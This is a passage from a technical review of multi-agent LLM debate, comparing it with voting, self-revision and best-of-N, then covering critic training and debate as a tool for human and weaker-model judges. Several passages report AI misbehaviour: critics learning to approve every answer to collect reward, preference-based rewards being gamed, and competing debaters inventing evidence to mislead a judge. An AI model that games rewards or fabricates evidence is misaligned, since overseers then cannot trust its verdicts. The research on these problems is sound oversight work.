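Debate tied with the vote on three tasks and lost on the fourth, although it used 3.4 times as many tokens. It also did not beat voting across 80 teams of three different models, scoring 88.4% against 89.4% for a vote among the same models. Discussion in these mixed teams corrected real errors, overturning a wrong first majority more often than discussion among identical agents (63.7% against 42.9%). However, nine independent votes corrected at least as many errors.

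Ferreira and colleagues also found that long transcripts had overflowed some models' context windows without warning, which can make debate look worse than it is. Before they fixed this, debate trailed the vote by 1.8 points on average. Other studies that did not check for overflow may have underestimated debate.

Comparing debate with agents that revise alone separates the value of another attempt from that of reading other agents' work. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran ten copies of a small model for three rounds and then took a vote. Each copy read the others' reasoning in one version, only its own previous answer in another, and reasoning about unrelated problems in a third.

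| Model and task | Debate, % | Revising alone, % | Unrelated reasoning, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| Ministral-3-8B, mathematics | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science and logic | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B, science and logic | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science and logic | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 |

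Debate scored below independent revision in every row, though the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

The result for unrelated reasoning suggests that an improvement after debate may not come from what the agents told one another. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found something similar with Llama 3.1 8B on 250 hard multiple-choice questions. Debate scored 56.7% with relevant messages and 55.0% with messages about other questions. Voting among 16 independent answers scored 58.1% and used about 30% fewer tokens than debate. The sample is too small to rule out an advantage for debate of up to about 3.5 points.

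Chun and Ahmed (2026), in *What Do Agents Communicate?*, removed different kinds of content from agents' messages and found that performance fell significantly without the reasoning or the verification. They did not test whether the agents could have done as well by spending the same tokens on their own reasoning.

### One agent that thinks for longer

A single agent can also use the same computation for one longer line of reasoning. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave each system the same limit on thinking tokens, not counting prompts and final answers. In the debate, two agents answered and criticised each other, and another model produced the final answer. The last column shows a system in which agents answered independently and a judge picked one answer. The figures are average accuracy for four models on two sets of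 questions that require combining several facts.

| Thinking-token limit | One agent, % | Debate, % | Judge picks an answer, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

Debate clearly beats the single agent only at a limit of 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning in either system. The single agent leads at 1,000 tokens, and the gap almost closes as the limit rises further. Debate probably used more tokens in total, because the limit doesn't count the text that agents read.

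In an exception to the averages, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0% with debate and 41.9% alone on the harder set of questions, with a limit of 5,000 tokens. Tran and Kiela found that a single Gemini agent often stopped thinking well before the limit. Asking it to consider several interpretations of the question before answering raised its score to 45.5%. Much of debate's lead may therefore have come from getting the model to use more of the tokens it was allowed.

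They also damaged the input to see when several agents might do better. When they replaced 70% of the words with random ones, a chain of agents that passed partial results along did better than a single agent. The single agent did better when they replaced 30% of the words, and also when they added irrelevant sentences instead of replacing words. Dividing the work may therefore help when the input is very unreliable, but the length of a request alone is a weaker reason to do it.

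Reading other agents' messages can also leave less room for thinking. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, studied agents whose reading and reasoning share one fixed window. If *W* is the size of the window, *q* the question, *m* the length of a message and *c* a small overhead, each of *n* agents has this much room to think:

*g* = *W* − *q* − (*n* − 1) × *m* − *c*

Each agent in a debate has to read the others' messages, which leaves fewer tokens for thinking. With a 4,000-token window, a 200-token question, 500-token messages and no overhead, each agent has 2,800 tokens left if there are three agents, but only 800 if there are seven. The vote did as well as or better than debate in 93% of 980 matched settings, and debate was significantly better in only 0.5%. The difference nearly disappeared when the window was large. For code, reading would use more tokens if every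 message contained a whole program.

### Tasks that agents can divide

Agents have little work to divide when they answer a question from a single prompt. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested tasks that require tools and many steps. Their 260 configurations combine nine models, six benchmarks and five ways of organising agents, with a shared limit on the total number of steps. The table shows the arrangement closest to debate, in which agents exchange messages directly and seek consensus.

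| Task | One agent, % | Agents in discussion, % |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 60.9 |
| Web research | 31.8 | 34.7 |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | 33.2 |

In financial analysis, one agent could examine regulatory filings while others examined other sources. In Minecraft, each step depended on the previous one, and the agents wasted steps looking up recipes and checking an inventory that everyone could see. The gain in finance is therefore better evidence that dividing work helps than that critique does.

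Across the whole study, adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This fits the benefit condition, but the threshold is only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explains about 37% of the variation in results, and adding agents slightly improved performance on the office tasks, where a single agent already succeeded well over 45% of the time.

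On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, every multi-agent arrangement did worse than a single agent, by 2% to 15% of the single agent's score. Each configuration covered only 20 issues, so the smaller losses could easily be noise.

### Results in favour of debate

*MADIAVE* compared debate with a vote that used the same number of calls, on its task of inferring product attributes. The model was GPT-4o, and the test covered 1,610 products. The main comparison gives debate 87.91% and a vote among ten answers 86.69%. But the debate figure combines the best round for each product category, and the detailed results are less consistent:

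| Method | Calls | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 85.68 |
| Vote | 10 | 86.69 |
| Debate, two agents and two rounds | 4 | 87.42 |
| Debate, two agents and five rounds | 10 | 86.83 |
| Debate, five agents and two rounds | 10 | 86.15 |

With ten calls, one version of debate scores 0.14 points higher than the vote and the other scores 0.54 points lower. Debate does best with four calls, beating the ten-call vote by 0.73 points, or about 12 products. That lead is within the margin of error, and the four-call version was the best of several settings tried on the same data. Still, it did at least as well as the vote with fewer than half the calls, which counts against the view that debate is only a compute-heavy way to sample.

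*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) is the one study with a positive average in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit. With up to about 20 times the computation of a single answer, the best vote scored 68.7%, the best debate 70.0% and the best mixture of agents 71.4%. In a mixture of agents, each layer of models reads the previous layer's answers and writes new ones. These scores did not all use the same amount of computation; the best vote used ten answers, while a mixture of five models in four layers would need about twenty.

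The data-cleaning study offers further support, since voting did not reproduce debate's gain in finding faulty cells.

### Shared and divided information

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a limit on what agents can learn from one another when they all have the same material. Let *Y* be the right answer, *X* the context that every agent reads, *X*₁ to *X*_K any private information they hold, and *H* the transcript of their debate:

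If *I*(*Y*; *X*₁, …, *X*_K | *X*) = 0, then *I*(*Y*; *H* | *X*) = 0.

If the agents' private information adds nothing about the answer beyond the shared context, their discussion adds nothing either. This follows from the data-processing inequality, as does the limit on debating an incomplete request.

But the theorem applies to an ideal reader that has already drawn every conclusion the context supports, and real models have not. The number 8,633 fully determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, yet most people would need time to find them. A colleague who suggests trying 89 adds no information in this technical sense but saves a lot of work. A critic can help in the same way by pointing out a consequence of the request that the proposer missed. Debate can therefore improve answers without contradicting the theorem, but the theorem does not imply anything about whether debate will beat a vote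 with the same computation.

Agents with different information can in principle do better together than any of them alone. Suppose one agent knows which solvent a laboratory uses and another knows which molecules react with it. They can reject an unsuitable molecule only if they share these facts and use them correctly.

This went badly in an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, in which five agents had to choose among four candidates. All of them saw four clues that favoured a wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six clues that favoured the right one.

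| Method | Right answer, % |
|---|---|
| Vote among 30 answers, each based on partial clues | 1.0 |
| Debate | 18.2 |
| Debate with messages about other problems | 24.8 |
| Random choice | 25.0 |
| One agent with all the clues | 92.5 |

Debate did much better than voting with about the same number of tokens, because most individual agents chose the wrong candidate and a vote reinforced their mistake. Debate was still worse than guessing. Every agent mentioned all of its private clues in only 6% of the problems. A single agent with all the clues was far more accurate and used 777 tokens, compared with 23,604 for debate. Putting all the information in one prompt is therefore the better choice, and dividing it among agents makes sense when privacy rules or the volume of information prevent that.

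A tool can also supply information that is missing from the request all the agents read. For example, a critic that opens a web page in a browser learns what the page does. A fair comparison then gives the single agent the same tool. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) includes such a comparison for small models writing Python. On HumanEval, one Llama model solved 46.7% of the problems alone and 57.3% when it revised its program after seeing the results of running it. A pipeline of two different models with the same kind of feedback solved 57.1%, so the second model added no measurable benefit.

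### Rivals for outputs that rarely repeat

Most of these comparisons use tasks where software can count identical answers. Generated programs and pictures rarely repeat exactly, and eight candidate molecules may all differ even in canonical form. When every candidate is different, a majority vote cannot choose between them, so its success on multiple-choice questions does not show that it would beat debate on structured outputs.

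If a checker can recognise a good output, the natural alternative to debate is best-of-N, which generates N outputs independently and keeps one that passes. With a perfect checker and a chance *p* that each output is right, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^N. The debate in the token example uses as many tokens as 15 samples. If each sample has a 10% chance of being right, best-of-15 succeeds 79% of the time, so debate has to succeed more often than that to be a better use of the tokens. This calculation assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of being right, and more samples will not help if the model always misunderstands a particular request.

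Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, derive a rule for choosing between methods under the same assumptions. With a large enough budget, the best method is the one with the highest value of:

−ln(1 − *p*) / *c*

Here *p* is the chance that one run succeeds and *c* is its cost. Suppose one call costs 10 cents and succeeds 15% of the time, and an agent run costs a dollar and succeeds 60% of the time. The values are 1.63 for the call and 0.92 for the agent run, so the single calls are the better buy. Two dollars buys 20 calls, with a 96% chance that at least one succeeds, or two agent runs, with an 84% chance.

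The test used 216 programming problems from the Codeforces competition site, with limits of $2 or 50 calls per problem. Independent attempts solved more problems than an agent that could run and debug its code, both at equal cost and at equal numbers of calls. They still solved more when the agent's budget was split among three separate runs.

However, the two methods may not have had equal access to the official judge. A problem counted as solved if the judge accepted any attempt, so independent sampling could get up to 50 verdicts, while an agent run seems to have submitted far fewer programs. Users with their own programming task have no official judge. The experiment also tested a single agent rather than a debate, on self-contained problems. Dong and Shigida note that agents have clear advantages in large software projects, where they must find and edit the right files.

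Without an official judge, a model can write both the programs and the tests. *RLAnything* (2026) describes a simple version that generates eight programs and eight tests independently, then keeps the program that passes the most tests. This would filter out many programs that crash or calculate the wrong result, but a program that misreads the request could still pass if the tests misread it the same way.

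When there is no checker, one model can read several independent outputs and choose one or combine them. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends this as the baseline for free-form outputs, using the same number of tokens as the debate. The 12,000 tokens in the earlier example would be enough for nine candidates and one call that reads them all and writes the final output.

Letting a judge pick among independent answers is not always better than debate. In Tran and Kiela's results, it was 5.5 points worse than debate at 1,000 thinking tokens and equal to it at 10,000. Dividing the small budget among several agents may have left each with too few tokens to reason well. The answers in those tests were short and factual, and judging nine long programs could be harder.

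For structured outputs, some of the best evidence against simple resampling comes from loops that give specific feedback. In Jaiswal and colleagues' study, refining images worked better than choosing among independently generated ones. In MolGVR, the reviser recovered far more rejected molecules with one attempt at each than fresh sampling did with five.

These loops had feedback that showed what to change, such as a missing object or a wrong functional group. The agents on Codeforces could also run their programs, but their most common weakness was choosing an algorithm that was too slow. A failed test can show that a program is too slow without showing how to make it faster, and a fresh attempt may be more likely to find a faster algorithm.

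## Training critics, and using critiques to help a human judge

Most of the critics described so far were general models following a prompt. A developer can also train a model to criticise, usually by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. Rewarding a critic solely for better revisions teaches it only part of its task.

### Rewarding the verdict as well as the revision

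Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, trained critics on mathematics problems. One model answers the question, the critic says whether the answer is right and comments on it, and the first model revises. Only the critic learns. Xi and colleagues began with three rewards that depend on the answers alone:

| Reward | How it scores a critique | Critic that results |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 1 if the revised answer is right, otherwise 0 | Too cautious |
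| Improvement | Score of the revised answer minus score of the first | Too cautious |
| Correction | 1 for turning wrong into right, 0.2 for keeping right answers right, otherwise 0 | Too eager |

The cautious critics learned to protect right answers but hardly improved at getting wrong ones fixed. The outcome and improvement rewards probably had the same effect because they differ only by the first answer's score, which the critic cannot change. The eager critic repaired more answers but also spoiled more. Under the correction reward, spoiling a right answer lowers the critic's reward by 0.2 and repairing a wrong one raises it by 1, so a critic that spoils four answers for every one it repairs still gains reward overall.

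Whichever reward was used, the critic got better at recognising either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at the other. Xi and colleagues suspect this is because none of the rewards scores the critic's verdict. The critic's reward depends on what the reviser does, so it gets no reward for a correct objection if the reviser fails to fix the answer, and no penalty for a false one if the reviser ignores it. When most first answers are right, a critic can also get most of the outcome reward by approving everything.

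Critique-RL therefore trains the critic in two stages. Let *r*_verdict be 1 if the critic judges the first answer correctly, and *r*_revision be 1 if the revised answer is right. The rewards are:

Stage one: *r* = *r*_verdict

Stage two: *r* = *r*_revision + 0.2 × *r*_verdict

A penalty in stage two also keeps the critic close to its stage-one version, so that it does not forget how to judge while it learns to advise. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B on MATH, a set of competition problems:

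| Critic | Final answers right, % | Verdicts right, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9 | |
| Trained on example critiques | 44.2 | 66.5 |
| First iteration, stage one | 45.9 | 78.7 |
| First iteration, stage two | 48.6 | 82.8 |
| Second iteration, stage one | 49.5 | 85.0 |
| Second iteration, stage two | 51.0 | 86.5 |

Ordinary training on example critiques accounts for 7.3 of the 11.7 points gained in the first iteration. The two-stage method scored about 2.5 points higher than its best rival, which rewarded only the outcome of revision and reached 46.1%. The evidence for using two separate stages is weaker, because skipping stage one still gave 47.6%, and the drop of about 1 point could be chance. Rewarding verdicts has a clearer effect on their accuracy, which fell from 82.8% to 77.7% when Xi and colleagues removed the terms that protect it in stage two.

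The critic is trained with an answer key but works without one afterwards. The gain carried over to two sets of problems outside the training data, though both are also mathematics. Accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.3% on SVAMP and from 15.1% to 16.8% on the much harder TheoremQA. In a comparison of computation, a vote over several critique-and-revise runs beat a vote over three times as many independent answers.

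For programs or molecules, a test suite or a chemistry toolkit could replace the answer key. The critic would then miss the same kinds of errors that the checker misses.

### Training without an answer key

Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, used a judge model instead of an answer key, which let them train critics for dialogue and summaries as well as question answering, mathematics and code. The critic writes four critiques of each draft, and the reviser writes five revisions from each critique. Qwen2.5-72B then compares every revision with the draft, once in each order. The reward, which Yu and colleagues call critique utility, is the share of comparisons the revision wins, with ties counting half:

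CU(*c*) = P(revision preferred to draft | critique *c*)

Training moves the critic towards a new distribution over critiques:

*p*\*(*c*) ∝ *p*(*c*) × exp(CU(*c*) / *β*)

Here *p*(*c*) is the probability that the untrained critic would write *c*, and a smaller *β* gives utility more weight.

They tested the critics on prompts from seven datasets that they had not used in training, with GPT-4 as the judge. For a critic based on Llama 3 8B, average utility rose from 75.8% to 84.3%. A version trained on the judge model's preferences among critiques, without regard to the revisions, scored only 72.9%.

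A reward based on a model's preferences is open to the gaming described earlier, so the tests with known answers are better evidence. On grade-school mathematics, revisions guided by the trained critic were right 71.0% of the time, compared with 58.1% for the untrained one. On MBPP's short Python problems, the figures were 41.1% and 39.3%, a gain of only 1.8 points.

### A small critic for a large coding agent

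The critics in both studies read a finished answer. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained critics with 4 and 8 billion parameters to interrupt a coding agent while it works. Every five or ten steps, the critic reads what the agent has done, checks for 12 kinds of error (such as repeating a failed command) and suggests a direction in a sentence or two. It must not write code or commands. In one case, the agent's editing command kept inserting duplicate copies of a method. The critic pointed out the repetition and told the agent to rewrite the code another way, which solved the issue.

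Claude Opus 4.6's judgments serve as the ground truth for what makes a good critique. The small critics first learn to imitate Claude's critiques. The 4-billion-parameter critic then writes ten critiques at a time and learns to prefer the one Claude rates best for correctness and clarity over the one Claude rates worst. Gandhi and colleagues did not filter the examples by whether the agent eventually solved the task, so the training signal does not depend on tests.

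The agents themselves stay unchanged. The figures are percentages of issues solved on SWE-bench Verified with the smaller critic:

| Coding agent | No critic | Untrained critic | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8 | 10.2 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0 | 20.2 | 26.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.8 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6 | 29.8 | 35.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4 | 16.8 | 34.8 |
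| o3-mini | 19.0 | 20.4 | 28.2 |

Some of this gain comes from agents submitting a patch more often. GLM-4.7-Flash did so in 36% of its runs without a critic and in 79% with the trained critic, whose messages include a reminder when the step limit is near. More frequent submission cannot explain the result for GPT-OSS-120B, which already submitted a patch in 95% of its runs. Comparing the trained critic with the untrained one is fairer, and in that comparison training helped every agent.

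The critic transfers well to new agents, since its training data came from only two models, and only one of them is in the table. Transfer to new tasks is less certain because the training issues came from the same software projects as the test issues. On 300 issues in other programming languages, the larger critic raised the share solved from 9.7% to 11.7% for one agent and from 1.3% to 3.3% for another, or six more issues each. All six agents are weak by current standards, so the results provide little evidence about agents that already solve most of the benchmark.

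Without the ban on writing code, the experiment would partly measure the critic's own programming. When Claude itself acted as critic and could give detailed instructions, Qwen3-32B solved 40.6% of the issues, against 26.8% with general advice only. But in 23 of the 50 cases examined, the agent had copied more than 30% of its patch from the critic.

### Learning from a debate's conclusion

Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Debate, Train, Evolve*, used debate to train a single model, which then answers alone. Several agents debate each question until they agree or the rounds run out, in which case the majority answer stands. The model then practises on the same questions and earns this reward:

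*r* = 2 × (matches the group's answer) + 0.5 × (follows the format) + 0.5 × exp(−length / 120)

The last term favours answers with fewer tokens. The process uses no answer key, so the model is also rewarded for reproducing the group's mistakes. Srivastava and colleagues tried to make the debates more reliable by requiring each agent to criticise its own answer and two others, and to give a new reason whenever it changed its answer. On GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school problems, this reduced the rate at which agents abandoned their own answers to follow others, from 28% to 13%.

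After one cycle, six models scored on average 8.9 points higher on GSM-Plus than before training, and 2.4 points higher than three-agent debates. The comparison is flawed because the models had probably practised on the test questions, though without seeing the answers. The training pool held 10,552 questions, the same number as the whole benchmark.

The transfer results avoid this problem. After training on ordinary grade-school mathematics, the models gained an average of 2.5 points on hard science questions and 1.7 on commonsense questions, although the smallest model lost 2.2 points on the commonsense questions. A second cycle brought little or no further gain.

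It is hard to tell how much the debate contributed, because the main experiments include no model trained the same way on a simple majority vote, and the rewards for format and brevity may have helped by themselves. The method also uses exact matching to decide whether an answer agrees with the group's, so it would not suit most programs.

### A better answer and a better judge

Critique-RL's critiques raise answer accuracy on MATH from 36.9% to 48.6%, but a person who receives a revised answer still cannot tell whether it is right. To decide whether to use an output, people need a reason they can check for themselves. For example, a chemist can check the claim "Counting from the aldehyde, position 4 carries a methoxy group" by counting around the ring.

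The critiques people prefer can differ from the ones that most help a reviser. Yu and colleagues had people compare critiques and, separately, the resulting revisions. On question answering, people preferred the critiques from the model trained on the judge's preferences between critiques (40.0% to 32.5%, the rest ties), but preferred the revisions based on critiques from the model trained on critique utility (47.5% to 37.5%). This is weak evidence, with 40 responses per task, but it fits the pattern in the automatic scores.

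The contest that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 is meant to give a human judge such reasons. The two agents state their answers and then take turns making short statements. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of argument to a point that is easy to check, rather than weigh every fact about both places.

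The same idea works for quantities too large to verify directly. Irving and colleagues describe it for counting prime numbers, but a data table is a simpler example. Suppose an agent gives a false total for a column of a million numbers, and its opponent demands a subtotal for each half. If the subtotals do not add up to the total, the judge can see the error. Otherwise, at least one subtotal is false, and the opponent picks that half to divide again. After 20 divisions, a single number is left, which the judge can check against the table.

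In complexity theory, a judge who can only do quick checks can verify solutions to problems in the class NP. Debate with perfect play extends this to PSPACE, a class that includes perfect strategy in Go with a limit on the number of moves. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy. Whether debate works with human judges depends on their claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as an empirical question.

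"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment with handwritten digits. Two agents argued about which digit an image showed by revealing pixels to a simple classifier, which saw nothing else. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The agents could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them. An agent arguing in words can invent evidence.

### What the judge can see

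In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that natural-language debate helped a judge answer questions about a long passage that only the debaters could read. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that such gains shrink when the judge can read the passage too, which suggests that the debaters had helped partly by finding the relevant evidence.

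Someone judging a program or a picture can usually see all of it but lacks the skill or time to check it. Elasky and colleagues studied this situation using weaker models as judges. A strong model, the proposer, proposed a solution to a programming-contest problem or a visual logic puzzle, and an equally strong critic agreed or disagreed with it. The judge saw the task, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was right. In a comparison condition called consultancy, the proposer defended its solution to the judge with no critic present.

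The third column shows how much the critic raised macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores on right and wrong solutions. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from critic, points | Judge checked, without → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
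| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three successful pairs, the gain came mainly from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions, often because the critic had given them something specific to test, such as an input on which the program fails. In the two pairs without a gain, the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion without checking it. The critics in those pairs were also no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions. Either could explain the lack of a gain, and five pairs are too few to tell which does.

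One critique was enough, since removing the rebuttals left the judges' scores unchanged and 94% to 99% of their verdicts in the successful pairs stayed the same. On code, a second proposer defending its own solution did not close the gap, so more text or computation alone does not explain the benefit.

### Human judges

Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the models sometimes invented problems. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 507 people instead judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides.

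Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but with about 90 people in this part of the study, the final figure is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Some of the rise could also have come from guessing. The researchers had arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the topic, and anyone who gave up that belief and guessed would have pulled the average towards 50%. Still, a single advisor arguing for one answer produced no gain (51.3% before, 48.8% after), though that group started near 50%, so guessing would not have raised its accuracy.

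People who were more confident after the debate were more often right. In a larger pool that included people who went on to discuss the debate in groups, 61.3% of all judgements were right, compared with 75.0% of those made with at least 85% confidence. Only 28% of judgements were made with that much confidence. A user could act on those and send the rest for a closer check.

Users of structured outputs can often test a critic's claim by running the program or counting the objects. These participants could not, because a reader of a debate about supersonic aircraft has only the arguments.

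### When agreement hides the doubt

The agents' incentives affect how much a judge can learn from them. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, competing agents invented evidence and consensus-seeking agents dropped their disagreements. The researchers also tested a collaborative version, in which debaters add evidence the other has missed, concede correct points, and look for weaknesses in their own claims. A program checks that their quotations are exact. The task was to spot errors in GPT-4's responses, and the scores are F2, which gives more weight to finding every error than to avoiding false alarms. The first model in each pair also served as the judge.

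| Debaters | Better model alone | Opposing sides | Seeking consensus | Collaborating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 82.2 | 56.4 | 85.0 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini | 82.2 | 80.2 | 85.5 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 24.9 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7 | 57.0 | 81.6 | 84.7 |

Changing the judge moved the competitive score by almost 24 points in the first two rows and barely affected the others. The competitive version does worse partly because it makes agents argue even when both began with the same verdict. Skipping those debates helped, but it still scored lower than the collaborative version. These results don't contradict Khan and colleagues, because Chen and colleagues show only that competition cannot guarantee informative arguments, since a debater may gain as much from a misleading claim as from a true one.

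Consensus does fairly well in the table, but it can hide disagreement that would help a human judge. Suppose two critics each assess 80% of outputs correctly and make independent mistakes. Before they talk, they give the same verdict on 68% of outputs, and that shared verdict is right 94% of the time. They differ on the other 32%, so the judge knows to look more closely at those. If they then discuss every output until they agree, and resolve their disagreements no better than chance, the judge sees unanimous verdicts on everything. Those verdicts are right 80% of the time, the same as each critic alone, but the judge no longer has any disagreement to show which outputs need a closer look.

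The human-judge study found a related effect in panels of model judges: when three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus after a debate, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Among people, discussing the debate in a group left accuracy at about 62%, while a vote weighted by each person's confidence reached 65.3% without discussion. A critique loop can preserve critics' individual judgments by recording each verdict before the critics read one another's, and showing the user where they differed.
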